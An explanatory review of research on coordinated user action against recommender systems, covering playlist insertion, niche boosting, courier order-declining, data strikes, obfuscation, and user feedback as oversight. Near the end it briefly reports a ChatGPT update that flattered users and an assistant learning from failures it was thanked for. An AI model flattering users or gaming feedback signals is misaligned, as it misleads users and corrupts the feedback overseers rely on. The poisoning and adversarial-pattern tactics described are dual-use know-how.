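One strategy targets rare songs. Nearly half of the tracks in the dataset occur only once, so the model has very little evidence about what should follow them. Each member of the group inserts the new song directly after the least common song in their playlist, where a single insertion may outweigh all the model's other evidence about what comes next.

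The other strategy targets popular songs. Members find the song that occurs most often across all their playlists and put the new song just before it. The model treats the sequences of songs before the same hit as similar, so the members' insertions reinforce one another. Members whose playlists don't include that hit repeat the procedure with the next most common song.

### Twenty-five times, or forty

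Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measure the return on the members' effort as amplification:

amplification = [*S*(α) − *S*(0)] / α

Here α is the share of playlists that the collective changes, and *S*(α) is the share of test playlists for which the model then recommends the song. *S*(0) is the value of *S* without collective action, which is zero for a new song. An amplification of 1 means that the song is as common in the recommendations as in the training playlists.

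Small collectives that targeted rare songs reached an amplification of up to 25. An average song that appears in equally many playlists has an amplification of only about 0.6, because the model under-recommends rare songs. The study's other headline figure, 40, is roughly the ratio of these two amplifications.

Both figures are compatible with the song being recommended only rarely. The smallest collective for which Baumann and Mendler-Dünner report a 25-fold gain changed 60 playlists, or 0.006 per cent of the 980,000. Multiplying by 25 gives about 15 recommendations per 10,000 playlists, compared with less than one for an average song in 60 playlists.

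They also suggest that an amplification of 25 could raise an artist's income from $40 to $1,000, but stress that the example is only illustrative. The estimate assumes that streams grow 25-fold, but amplification compares a song's recommendations with its share of playlists, not with its earlier streams.

Larger groups get fewer recommendations per playlist but more in total. The rates below are the average amplification multiplied by the share of playlists changed.

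| Playlists changed | Amplification, after rarest song | Recommendation rate | Amplification, random position | Recommendation rate |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| About 200 (0.02%) | 22.8 | 0.46% | 0 | 0% |
| 980 (0.1%) | 16.4 | 1.6% | 3.4 | 0.34% |
| 1,960 (0.2%) | 10.7 | 2.1% | 4.3 | 0.86% |

Results varied widely around the averages. For 980 playlists, the standard deviation across five repetitions was 7.4. With about 2 per cent of playlists, targeting popular songs worked better and reached an amplification of 10, which means the song was recommended for one playlist in five.

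Placing the song at an agreed, fixed position barely amplified it. When every member put it first, second, fourth or sixth, amplification was zero at all three group sizes in the table, and in eighth place it never exceeded 0.07. An opening song has nothing before it for the model to link it with. The other positions may have failed because playlists begin in so many different ways that too few insertions followed the same songs to have an effect. Random positions did better in the larger groups, perhaps because some insertions landed after a rare song.

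The best results also assume that members know how common every song is in the training data. As a substitute, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner collected the stream counts that Spotify displayed in 2024, long after the playlists were made. With these counts, a collective holding 0.1 per cent of playlists kept about half of its amplification, and one holding 1 per cent kept over 85 per cent. Real fans might do better with up-to-date counts. Their tastes would also be more alike than those of the study's collectives, which were random samples of playlists, but it is unclear whether that would help.

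### How a recommender loses a minority's tastes

Fans of a new song want the model to learn about something it has never seen, but users may also want a recommender to serve people whose tastes it has overlooked. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, revised February 2026) models how this neglect arises and how mainstream users could correct it by engaging with niche items.

The recommender models start from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Each entry is a rating that stands for all of the user's engagement with the item, such as likes, comments and views. The platform sees only part of the table, so it assumes that a few patterns of taste explain most of it. A low-rank approximation rebuilds the table from the strongest patterns and drops the weaker ones.

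Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 readers like only thrillers and 10 like only poetry.

| Readers | True rating, thrillers | True rating, poetry | Platform's estimate, thrillers | Platform's estimate, poetry |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 100 thriller readers | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 poetry readers | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The strength of a pattern is its singular value, which in a table this simple is the square root of the sum of the squared ratings in the column. That gives √(100 × 4²) = 40 for thrillers and √(10 × 4²) = 12.6 for poetry. If the platform drops every pattern weaker than 15, it loses the only information it had about the poetry readers. Their estimated ratings are then all zero, so the platform recommends the most popular item, thrillers.

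Gaps in the data can have the same effect. Fedorova and colleagues give an example in which ten people rate ten items, and two of them each like one item that nobody else likes. If the platform happens to miss those two of the 100 ratings, the simplest way to fill in the table shows both people as liking nothing.

### How much to boost

Thriller readers can help by engaging with poetry even though they don't enjoy it. The table below shows the effect of the different ratings they might give it. Total enjoyment is the sum of everyone's true ratings of what the platform recommends to them.

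| Who boosts poetry | Rating they give it | Strength of weaker pattern | Poetry readers receive | Boosters receive | Total enjoyment |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Nobody | – | 12.6 | Thrillers | – | 400 |
| 50 thriller readers | 1 | 13.5 | Thrillers | Thrillers | 400 |
| 50 thriller readers | 3 | 18.1 | Poetry | Thrillers | 440 |
| 50 thriller readers | 5 | 22.4 | Poetry | Poetry | 240 |
| All 100 thriller readers | 3 | 10.0 | Thrillers | Thrillers | 400 |

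A poetry rating of 1 from the boosters is too low to preserve the poetry pattern. A rating of 3 raises the pattern above 15, and the boosters still get thrillers because they rate those 4. If they rate poetry 5, the platform treats them as preferring poetry and stops recommending the thrillers they like.

The last row shows that a campaign can also have too many members. If every thriller reader gives poetry a 3, a moderate liking for poetry becomes part of the thriller pattern, and nothing distinguishes the people who want only poetry. With a rating of 3, any number of boosters from 8 to 77 would work in this example, but 78 would be too many.

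Fedorova and colleagues prove that boosting succeeds if the boost, η, is lower than every mainstream user's highest rating and

*t*² < min(σ², *c*η² + *b*) − η × √*n* × *A*

Here *t* is the strength below which the platform drops a pattern, σ is the strength of the weakest mainstream pattern, *c* is the number of boosters and *n* is the number of popular items. *A* is the boosters' combined rating of the popular item they like most as a group, and *b* is the sum of the squared ratings that the niche item already has.

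The subtracted term makes the guarantee harder to meet for collectives whose members all like the same thing. If the members share one favourite, the guarantee never applies, although boosting may still work, as it does for the 50 thriller readers. The guarantee can apply to a more varied collective. Suppose there are 16 popular genres with 25 readers each, and one reader of each genre gives poetry a 3. The right-hand side is min(400, 304) − 48 = 256, which exceeds 15² = 225, so these 16 people are certain to succeed.

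The proof assumes that the niche item's fans like nothing else and that the two groups share no tastes, though the paper also proves a version for groups whose tastes overlap. A real collective would have to estimate most of the quantities in the formula. Small errors in these estimates do no harm, but outsiders have no obvious way to find out where a platform drops a pattern.

### A simulated campaign for ten authors

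To test the idea on messier data, Fedorova and colleagues used Goodreads, a site where people list and rate books. They trained a small language model on the histories of 85,238 readers of young-adult fiction. Given up to 25 of a reader's interactions with books from before 2015, the model had to pick which two of four books from 2015 the reader had put on their shelf. On 21,310 other readers, it got both right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for random guessing, but it strongly favoured popular authors.

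The team then simulated a campaign for ten less popular authors. The collective was very large, made up of 80 per cent of the training readers who had shelved one of the 30 most popular books and none of the target books. In each of these readers' records, the team replaced the less popular of the two 2015 books with a target book. It also added four-star ratings for older books by one, three or seven of the ten authors, and trained a new model on each version.

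To test these models, the team took readers who had actually shelved a target book and gave the model each reader's two true choices alongside two books by popular authors. Across all ten authors, the original model picked the target book in 47 of 149 cases (32 per cent), compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. After the campaign with one added rating per reader, the model picked it in 145 cases (97 per cent). Adding more ratings did not improve the result further.

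This is a large improvement, but the test included only people who wanted the target books. The altered records taught the model that a target book was a correct answer for most fans of bestsellers, so it may have learned to pick any target book it saw. Testing it with the same books on readers who had not shelved them would show whether it had learned who likes these authors or just to recommend them regardless of the reader.

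The simulation also provides little evidence about how large a collective needs to be, because it tested only one size, four-fifths of the readers of bestsellers. Organising that many readers would be far harder than finding 60 playlist owners. Fedorova and colleagues expect that a smaller collective would work too, but they didn't test one because retraining the model was expensive.

### Who pays for the extra recommendations

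Recommendations are limited, so the new song takes each of its recommendations from another song. When a collective changed 1 per cent of playlists, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found no systematic loss for songs at any level of popularity, and no other song's recommendations changed nearly as much as the new song's. Even with large collectives, fewer than 15 per cent of the new song's recommendations displaced a song that the playlist's owner had chosen.

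These averages are reassuring for artists as a group, but a few obscure artists could lose all their recommendations without noticeably changing the average. The dataset contains more than two million songs, most of which are hardly ever recommended.

Listeners also seem to lose little. The model's other recommendations stayed about as accurate as before, including those for the collective's own members. The study could not measure whether anyone liked the new song, because it appeared in no real playlist. On a live service, people might skip it, and the recommender would learn from those skips too.

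In the Goodreads simulation, Fedorova and colleagues emphasise that the share of readers for whom the model got at least one book right fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Random guessing would achieve this five times out of six, so the measure is lenient. The share with both books right fell from 66.9 per cent to between 64.0 and 65.1 per cent. The action may also have harmed other little-known authors, because each simulated member replaced the less popular of their own two books with the target.

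Either tactic could also serve undeserving causes. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that their tactic could help popular artists gain still more exposure, and that one person who controls many playlists could use it the same way. Popular artists have more fans to recruit, so widespread use could leave new artists no better off.

### Protest that helps the platform

Fedorova and colleagues show that a platform can gain when users boost neglected content, even though those users often see it as a protest against the algorithm. One of the two kinds of platform they consider is designed to make accurate recommendations, so its payoff is the users' total enjoyment. In the poetry example, a successful campaign raises this payoff from 400 to 440.

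The other platform aims for engagement, and its payoff is the sum of all the ratings it receives. Without a campaign, this sum is 440. When 50 thriller readers rate poetry 3, they add 150 and bring it to 590. The platform gains even when the campaign backfires. If the readers rate poetry 5, the sum rises to 690 while total enjoyment falls to 240.

The engagement result is close to true by definition, because the boosters add ratings and take none away. In practice, people who spend time liking poetry videos may spend less time on thrillers. Advertisers may also pay less for the attention of people who are pretending to be interested. Still, the result suggests that some platforms have little reason to stop such campaigns, and that giving a platform more engagement is a poor way to put pressure on it.

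### Who tries to influence other people's feeds

Fedorova and colleagues also surveyed 100 Americans on the research site Prolific in May 2025. While 92 believed their behaviour affected their own recommendations, only 57 thought it affected other people's.

Twenty people had deliberately engaged with content so that others would see it, and twenty had deliberately avoided content to keep others from seeing it. Eight of these 32 people had done both. Most of those who boosted content wanted to support a source they liked or approved of. One had liked, shared, saved and commented on a TikTok video by a woman raising money for a personal cause. Among those who avoided content, eight wanted to limit content they considered harmful and seven mentioned politics.

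The survey is too small to show how common this is among users in general, and anyone who had done it even once could answer yes. The survey also doesn't show coordination. Most of the quoted answers describe one person acting alone, although the woman raising money had asked viewers to help spread her video. Still, some users already know the idea, so an organiser would not have to explain it from scratch to everyone.

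### The nearest test on a live service

Neither the playlist tactic nor the boosting strategy appears to have had a published test on a live recommender. Luo and colleagues ran their sleep-reminder experiment on a live service, but the platform changed what users saw and nobody coordinated the users' reactions.

*Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news* (Matias, 2023) describes the closest test, run with the volunteer moderators of r/worldnews, a Reddit news forum with over 14 million members. When someone posted an article from a site that members often reported as unreliable, software randomly assigned the discussion to have no message, a message asking readers to check the article's claims and post links to evidence, or a message that also suggested voting the article down. The software then recorded each article's rank every four minutes, across 1,104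 discussions.

Matias and the moderators feared that fact-checking would backfire, because extra comments might look like popularity and push the article up. Matias's preregistered analysis found no clear effect. A later, exploratory analysis, which accounted for articles from different groups sometimes competing in the same ranking, found that the fact-checking message lowered articles by as much as 25 places out of 300, enough to take one off the front page.

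The message that also suggested downvoting had no detectable effect on rank, even though both messages lowered articles' vote scores. This makes it less clear how the fact-checking message worked. The main result also needs to be replicated, because Matias chose the analysis behind it after seeing the first one fail.

Even if the result holds up, the Reddit experiment tested something simpler than getting a model to learn an association. According to the partial source code Reddit had published, its default ranking depended on an article's votes and age. Votes can move an article in such a ranking within minutes, without retraining, and their effect fades as the article gets older. By contrast, fans who add a song to their playlists have to wait for the service to retrain its model, and the service may filter out their edits first.

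Fans could run a fairer test. They could pick twenty new songs by equally obscure artists, choose ten at random and add only those ten to their playlists. They could then use fresh accounts with ordinary playlists to count how often the service recommended each of the twenty over the following months. At the rates in the offline study, a collective with 0.006 per cent of playlists would need thousands of these checks to see any difference, while one with 0.2 per cent would need only a few hundred.

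## Campaigns users have run, and data they have withheld or scrambled

Fans, readers and couriers have run coordinated campaigns on live services, though almost always without a control group. When organisers say that a campaign worked, they may mean that many people took part, that the system's output changed, or that the campaign caused the change. Each claim is harder to prove than the one before. For example, a song that climbs a chart during a fan campaign may have climbed because of radio play that week.

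### Fan clubs

Some of the largest campaigns come from Chinese fans of pop stars. For *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), researchers followed 12 of their fan clubs from 2021 to 2023. They observed and interviewed 43 "core fans", who plan the campaigns, and interviewed 15 "general fans", who carry them out. Two of the researchers also took part, liking, reposting and commenting for an hour or two each weekday. Core fans sometimes adopted their suggestions.

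The fan clubs have at least 100,000 followers each, and some have over a million. The core fans who organise them guess that about 10 per cent of followers join in routine liking and sharing, which would be 50,000 people in a club of 500,000. They guess that 3 to 5 per cent take on more complicated tasks, and that up to 20 per cent help with a major event such as an album release.

Core fans find out what to ask for by trial and error, which they call "decoding" the algorithm. They collect tutorials that other fan clubs publish, combine the most promising advice, test it with their own members and revise it. An employee of the company behind Weibo, a Chinese social network, told one core fan that interacting with the top post on a topic helps the topic trend. Her club tried this, the topic trended for about two hours, and she announced that the new tutorial was useful. This is weak evidence,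 because it is a single success with no similar topic for comparison, but it is typical of the evidence core fans have.

Bad advice can hurt a campaign. Weibo ranks comments by a score called "heat", and fans try to raise a favourable comment by stacking replies beneath it. Core fans believe this works only for paying members who have interacted with the account on at least five of the past 30 days. If other fans join in, they say, Weibo may mistake them for bots and push their comments to the bottom. Organisers of very large fandoms therefore tell everyone to avoid the tactic, while smaller and better-organised groups reserve it for fans who qualify. Careless members also worked against their own collective in the résumé experiment.

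Organisers also try to make the work easy. One wrote separate instructions for the phone app and website of BiliBili, a video site, because the app needs a tap every 20 minutes while the website can repeat a video unattended. She asks fans to play videos in the morning, when many are at a computer at work. Most tutorials are pictures, which fans find clearer than text and easier to share than video.

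Many fans still doubt that the work is worthwhile. One said that her effort might make no difference and that others would do it if she didn't, which is the free-riding problem that Hardt and colleagues modelled. Core fans try to make followers feel guilty by telling them that their idol has nobody else. Some clubs also consider participation when they allocate priority access to concert tickets, which gives fans a personal reason to take part, since they can enjoy the idol's success whether or not they helped.

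The evidence that fans took part is strong, because the researchers watched the campaigns and joined in. Some evidence also suggests that fans changed what platforms showed. Weibo and Melon, a South Korean music service, both rewrote their rules in response, which they would have had little reason to do if the campaigns had no effect. It is much less clear whether any particular campaign worked, because core fans judge success largely by whether their idol's comments and topics rank above those of rivals, and they can't see what would have happened otherwise. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied mainly successful fan communities.

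Many of the fans' targets are simple counts, which fans can raise without the system having to learn anything. If fans play a song a million more times, its play count rises by a million unless the service discards some of the plays. Fans are less sure how to influence more complex rankings. According to one rumour, a BiliBili video needed 100,000 plays in a day to reach the trending list, but some videos got there with fewer and others passed that number without appearing.

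*Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) lists 30 cases of collective action on platforms. In one, a band asked its fans to play an album of silent 31-second songs, which earned $20,000 before Spotify removed it. There is little doubt that the campaign caused this, because few people would have played the album without being asked. But the fans were again exploiting a payment rule and did not have to change what a model learned.

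### Boosting overlooked creators

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* reports that readers in TikTok's book communities have organised to engage more with the work of marginalised authors, whom they believe the algorithm suppresses. The paper cites these campaigns as the inspiration for its Goodreads simulation. It does not measure whether TikTok then recommended those authors more often, so there is evidence that people took part but not that they changed the system.

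The effect would be hard to measure even with good data, because a video that asks people to support an author also advertises that author. Viewers may search for the books because the video persuaded them, which would raise the author's numbers even if the recommender had learned nothing. Supporting a random half of a list of authors, as in the proposed test with twenty new songs, would separate the two effects.

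### #DeclineNow

In October 2019 two couriers in Pennsylvania, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, started a campaign to raise pay on DoorDash, an American food-delivery platform. They had noticed that when one courier declined an order, DoorDash offered it to another for slightly more. They urged couriers to decline any order that paid less than $7. By April 2021 their online forum, #DeclineNow, had 40,000 members, according to Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021), although it's unclear from this how many people were declining orders.

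There is some evidence that refusing an order raises the pay offered for it. Couriers often report increases of 25 cents per refusal. Sigg and colleagues recount that on Deliveroo, a similar service, the activist James Farrar refused one delivery for 90 minutes and saw the offer rise from £6.04 to £9.20.

It is harder to tell whether the campaign raised couriers' pay in general, and Bloomberg News found no reliable way to measure this. VICE's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* reports a test by couriers in which those who accepted every order earned $12.41 an hour before expenses, while those who declined selectively earned $21.15. Sigg and colleagues cite the test as evidence that the strategy works. But because some offers are better than others, a selective courier could earn more even if nobody else refused anything. To isolate the campaign's effect,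 researchers would have to compare offers in similar areas where the campaign has many members and where it has few.

Sigg and colleagues also built a mathematical model of the campaign. One order arrives each minute, and the platform offers it to a random idle courier for $4. Members refuse anything below $7, and each refusal adds 25 cents, so it takes 12 refusals to reach their price. Other couriers accept any offer. A member therefore gets an order only if the platform picks members 13 times in a row (it may pick the same person more than once). If *q* is the share of idle couriers who are members, this happens with probability *q*¹³.

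| Idle couriers who are members | Chance that a member gets the order, at $7 | Average pay if a non-member takes it |
|--|--|--|
| 50% | 0.01% | $4.25 |
| 70% | 1% | $4.55 |
| 90% | 25% | $5.14 |

When many couriers are idle, members do most of the refusing while non-members get most of the benefit. The problem is slightly less severe than it appears in the table, because non-members are often out delivering, so members make up a larger share of idle couriers than of the whole workforce.

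In the model, when couriers are scarce, members earn $6 an hour more than non-members, who gain nothing from the campaign. Each delivery takes 30 minutes, so 30 couriers are just enough to handle an order a minute. With 30 or fewer, there is never more than one idle courier, so a refused order comes straight back to the same person until the pay offered reaches $7.

Sigg and colleagues prove that couriers as a whole always earn more on average with the campaign than without it, but this follows largely from their assumptions. In the model, refusals take no time, customers never cancel and the platform never changes its rule, so couriers make the same number of deliveries for more money. DoorDash says that coordinated declining slows deliveries down, which could drive away customers and leave couriers with less work.

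Real platforms often have far more workers than jobs. Sigg and colleagues cite a study that found 200 to 650 ride-hailing drivers for fewer than 75 jobs in a large Asian city. They suggest that members of a collective work in shifts to reduce the surplus, although this also leaves fewer members refusing orders at any one time. In their simulations, shifts help only when the collective is large enough.

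Lindsey Cameron, who studies gig work, says in Marketplace's *What if gig workers could train the algorithms that determine their pay?* that the campaign can work, particularly in very small areas. The model partly supports this, since a smaller share of the workforce has to join before membership pays when the platform considers only ten idle couriers for each order.

Keeping members in line is also difficult. Moderators suspended people who questioned the $7 minimum, and one said she had suspended hundreds. The law professor Veena Dubal told Bloomberg News that such pressure may have contributed to whatever success the campaign has had. She added that DoorDash keeps attracting new couriers with bonuses, and that they accept the low offers because they don't know about the campaign.

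### Withholding data

One person withdrawing their data has almost no effect on a large company. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) describes a woman who was miserable for six weeks without the technology giants' services, while the companies were unaffected. In a data strike, many people withhold or delete their data together to make a system perform worse. Unlike boycotters, strikers can keep using the service, for instance through private browsing.

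In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes against a film recommender. They used two sets of ratings from the MovieLens website, trained the recommender without the strikers' ratings, and showed strikers only a general ranking of films by average score. To measure quality, they held back some of each person's ratings. If someone had rated ten of the held-back films highly, they checked how many of those ten were among the system's top ten predictions for that person.

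With everyone's data, the recommender found 77.4 per cent of these favourites in the smaller dataset, only 1.4 percentage points more than the general ranking. That difference is the whole benefit of personalisation, and the table shows how much of it is lost when 30 per cent of users strike.

| Benefit of personalisation lost | 6,040 users, 1 million ratings | About 138,000 users, 20 million ratings |
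|--|--|--|
| Across all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Among users who did not strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

Strikers give up all personalisation, so a strike by 30 per cent of users removes roughly 30 per cent of its benefit even if nobody else is affected. This accounts for most of the loss in the larger dataset, where the strike hardly affects the shared model because the remaining users' ratings contain much the same patterns. About 77 per cent of users would have to strike before non-strikers lost as much as they did in the smaller dataset.

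A boycott does far more damage than a strike. When 30 per cent of users left the smaller service, the share of favourites it found fell from 77.4 to 53.9 per cent, mainly because it could no longer recommend films to those who had left. Vincent and colleagues argue that strikes could still be costly, since Netflix has valued its recommender at $1 billion. They add that people who can't do without a service could still join a strike.

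A strike by similar people can harm the rest of their group more than it harms other users. When half of the women struck, recommendations for the other women worsened by 0.38 per cent, compared with 0.09 per cent for everyone else who hadn't joined. This could drive more women to a competitor, but the strike mainly hurts people whom the strikers may want to help.

Recruiting 30 per cent of users would be extremely hard. Vincent and colleagues consider it realistic because surveys found that 28 to 35 per cent of people in Europe and the United States had boycotted a product or bought one for political reasons. But those people acted over many different causes, and a data strike needs people to act against one company. Thirty per cent of Netflix's subscribers was about 55 million, according to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike?*. Even committed fan clubs expect only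 a tenth of their followers to join in on a normal day.

*Data Leverage* (2020) notes that deleting strikers' old data is effective only if the law can make companies retrain or delete models already trained on it. Otherwise, companies can keep using those models, although the models will gradually become outdated if people also stop supplying new data.

### Taking data to a competitor

People can also give their data to a company's competitor. In *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, Vincent and Hecht (2021) propose this “conscious data contribution” as another way to put pressure on the company and test it in simulations.

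The earlier strike results suggest why giving data to a competitor might work better than withholding it. In the larger dataset, 30 per cent of users is about 41,400 people. Their departure barely affected anyone else's recommendations, yet there are nearly seven times as many of them as there are users in the whole smaller dataset. Data that a large company could lose with little effect could therefore be enough for a small one to build a useful recommender. But the competitor must be able to use the data, and a good recommender is of little value if it has few films to recommend.

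People have left platforms in large numbers. Common Ground Workshop's *Taxonomy of Collective Action in Algorithmic Systems*, published for a 2026 conference session, lists the departure of academics from X to Bluesky and of queer women from TikTok to the Chinese app RedNote. It also gives the 2023 Reddit blackout as an example of a data strike. These cases show that people took part, but not that any recommender got better or worse as a result. People usually join a social network to be with other people, so they may move, and take their data with them, without meaning to put pressure on the platform they left.

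In an earlier Reddit blackout, 2,278 community leaders cut millions of readers off from large parts of the site and persuaded the company to negotiate, according to a study by Matias that Xiao and colleagues cite. The leaders had power because they could close busy forums, which hurt Reddit immediately, regardless of how its models learned.

### Scrambling data

Obfuscation means adding misleading activity to one's data so that inferences from it become unreliable. The browser extension AdNauseam does this by clicking on advertisements in the background. Common Ground Workshop says in its taxonomy that these clicks change how targeted advertising behaves towards users, but gives no measurements.

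Suppose someone sees 500 advertisements a month, 50 of them for shoes, and clicks on five, four of them for shoes. Shoes account for 80 per cent of the clicks, a clear sign of interest. If the extension clicks on all 500, shoes account for only 10 per cent, the same as their share of the advertisements, so the clicks reveal nothing about the person's interests.

If a browser extension clicks on every advertisement a person is shown, the company can still learn about the person's interests from their searches and purchases. It can also see that this person clicks on all of them instead of one in a hundred, and ignore the clicks. A test of whether the extension protects privacy should therefore compare accounts with and without it and check whether the company's inferences became less accurate, because a change in the advertisements alone would not show a gain in privacy.

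The evidence for other forms of obfuscation has similar gaps. Sigg and colleagues list Facebook users who checked in remotely at Standing Rock, the site of a pipeline protest, to confuse police who were allegedly monitoring locations. They also mention fan-fiction writers who published irreverent stories to spoil the text that AI companies collect. People clearly took part in both cases, but the list gives no evidence that they confused the police or degraded the AI models.

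Artists can use Glaze and Nightshade, tools that make small changes to pictures to stop image generators from learning an artist's style. This protection may not last. *Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, 2026) cites work by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showing that a company can train on data it collected before the tool existed, which the artist can no longer alter, or wait for a model that resists the changes.

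Bhange and colleagues propose a method that works without retraining. Suppose a photo-sharing site labels pictures automatically but often gets one kind wrong, so those pictures don't appear in searches. Users send the site many test pictures and record the labels it gives them. They train their own copy of the classifier on these labels, then use the copy to find a faint pattern that makes the correct label more likely when added to a picture. Everyone with that kind of picture can add the same pattern before uploading.

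In tests on three standard image collections, modest-sized groups closed most of the accuracy gap for the worst-served categories. Users working alone needed about 105 to 308 times as many queries in total to reach the same accuracy, and sharing the work could take less effort with as few as five to ten people. But the method needs the site to reveal the probability it gives each label, and Bhange and colleagues did not test it on a real platform. It also leaves the site's model unchanged, so people who don't know about the pattern get no benefit. A dishonest user could apply the pattern for the wrong label, which gives the site a reason to block it.

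### How platforms respond

Platforms can discard activity that looks artificial, change what counts in a ranking, or make a tactic less rewarding.

| Platform | What users did | What the platform did |
|--|--|--|
| Melon | Played songs repeatedly on mute | Stopped counting muted plays in 2023 |
| Weibo | Pushed celebrities up the list of trending topics | Created a separate list for entertainment in 2020 |
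| Weibo | Stacked replies under favourable comments | Revised its ranking rules several times |
| DoorDash | Declined low-paying orders | Rewarded high acceptance rates and hid part of the tip |

In November 2019, DoorDash told couriers that it would show only a minimum payment in advance, to "promote fairness" by giving more of them a chance at valuable orders. DoorDash's policies may not have been a direct response to #DeclineNow, but hiding the tip makes it harder to decline orders selectively. Some couriers got around this by running an old version of the app that revealed the full amount, according to VICE. Fans on Weibo also adjust their tactics each time the ranking rules change.

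In a 2025 talk, *Who Owns Robustness?*, Kulynych argues that this kind of arms race "structurally favors the system owner". Kulynych has long been sympathetic to the users' side, and five years earlier helped introduce Protective Optimization Technologies, tools that outsiders can use to resist harmful systems.

The owner of a learning system sees everyone's data and decides when to retrain, while a collective has to persuade thousands of people to learn a new tactic each time the rules change. Vincent and colleagues point out that companies could also simulate data strikes much more accurately than outsiders can. A company could use these simulations to prepare for a strike, or to identify groups whose data it can do without and ignore their demands.

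A possible reply is that some campaigns are too similar to ordinary use to filter out. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner limited their playlist tactic to one added song per playlist partly for this reason. Suppose 980 of 980,000 playlists belong to such a campaign, and the service's filter catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of ordinary playlists. It would flag 882 campaign playlists and about 9,790 ordinary ones, so more than nine in ten flagged playlists would belong to people who had not taken part.

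However, the service can compare playlists. A new song that suddenly appears in 980 of them, usually just after a rare song, stands out even if no single playlist does. The service could wait to see whether the playlists' owners listen to the song, but it would then be slower to recommend real hits. Organisers may also reveal a campaign themselves. Fan clubs publish their tutorials to reach as many people as possible, and platform staff can read them too.

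A platform can weaken a campaign without detecting it. Couriers who decline an order are making a real choice they are entitled to make, so DoorDash has no false data to remove. The company can still change what couriers see before they choose and reward those who accept more orders.

Platforms resist a campaign harder when it costs them more. Helping a little-known song costs a music service almost nothing, and boosting neglected creators may even increase engagement, whereas higher courier pay comes out of DoorDash's revenue. Kulynych's argument is most convincing when users want something the owner has a strong reason to refuse. Small campaigns with modest aims that rely on everyday actions are more likely to succeed.

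For the harder cases, Kulynych suggests using the same technical tools to audit systems instead of evading them. An outside group could check, for example, whether a credit-scoring system would reject an applicant whatever they did, or whether a model for allocating organ transplants would fail to prioritise a patient however ill they became. In 2020, Twitter users did something similar without special tools. They noticed bias in how the site cropped pictures, shared examples and kept up public pressure until the company abandoned the algorithm, according to Common Ground Workshop.

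## User signals as a form of human oversight

Kulynych's advice to audit systems instead of evading them gives outsiders a role in oversight. Human oversight is people's ability to notice when a system behaves badly and to correct or stop it. Developers test AI systems before release, but recommenders and some chatbots keep changing afterwards, so test results can soon be out of date, while users encounter every new version.

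Users can steer a system without overseeing it. Someone who gets more woodworking into their feed has not checked how the system behaves, and someone who gives flattery a thumbs-up steers the chatbot towards a fault. Users' signals can serve as oversight only if they meet five requirements, and they can fall short on each.

| Requirement | Example of failure |
|--|--|
| Users notice the fault | Facebook users blamed friends for posts that the filter had hidden |
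| The signal carries the meaning they intend | Simulated customers thanked an assistant that had failed them, and the system learned from its failures |
| The signal affects the system | One person's skips barely move a shared model |
| The effect lasts | Topics returned to some TikTok feeds after the accounts watched them again |
| The people who signal have a fair claim to decide for others | A small, untypical group of users left the hearts that shaped a chatbot's replies to everyone |

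Whether users have a fair claim to steer the system matters mainly when the model is shared. People can remove football from their own feed without anyone's agreement, but they need some justification for removing it from everyone's.

### Why users might make good overseers

Users far outnumber testers. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 100,000. A team that runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the fault. If the public has ten million conversations a day with the chatbot, the fault will occur about 100 times a day.

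Users also meet failures that testers wouldn't think to look for. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) points out that experts can test only the hypotheses they think of. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) explains that experts may lack the cultural knowledge to recognise a harm, and that some harms appear only when people use a system in a particular setting. For example, *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) describes a group discussing how search engines present disability. One member, who had searched for symptoms when a child in their own family was autistic, saw at once how the results could mislead families.

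Users can also act without the company's permission, as when they complained publicly about the update that made ChatGPT flatter users before OpenAI withdrew it. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that likes and reposts on X helped by showing that many people had the same problem.

Complaints about flattery spread easily because it affected almost everyone and made for funny or alarming screenshots. Complaints about a fault that affects few people or makes a dull story may never spread. At about the same time, Reddit users were describing severe delusions that seemed to have developed over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues saw no comparably decisive response from OpenAI, and suspect that individual stories on Reddit put less pressure on the company than a wave of similar posts on X. They also give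 the simpler explanation that OpenAI could undo the flattering update by restoring the previous version but had no such quick remedy for delusions.

### Why their signals are a poor substitute for judgement

Users see only the outputs they are given, so someone who is shown few advertisements for well-paid jobs can't tell whether other people are shown more. Some users also take a system's output as evidence about the world, which makes them unlikely to notice if it is biased. Seven of the 23 people in DeVos and colleagues' study thought that image searches should reflect reality and concluded that the results probably did. One saw mostly women in the pictures for an occupation and inferred that mostly women did that job.

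The operator decides what a signal means. It can count a skip against the video, its creator or its whole subject, and change the rule without telling anyone. Feedback forms allow more detail but also shape what people say. Frik and colleagues cite an analysis which concluded that ChatGPT's feedback interface encourages quick comments on performance and discourages users from discussing problems together.

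Behavioural signals also give some people more influence than others. Suppose ten people each watch 300 videos a day and ninety each watch 20. The ten heavy users produce 3,000 of the 4,800 reactions, or 63 per cent. If the system weights all reactions equally, a tenth of the users have more influence than everyone else combined. Organised groups gain a similar advantage by acting together.

Manipulators can use the same feedback buttons as everyone else. A group that wants to suppress a rival's videos can press "Not Interested" as easily as a group that has found a real fault. An operator can filter out coordinated activity, but the same filter may discard a justified protest, and the operator already has the advantage when it and its users keep adapting to each other's tactics.

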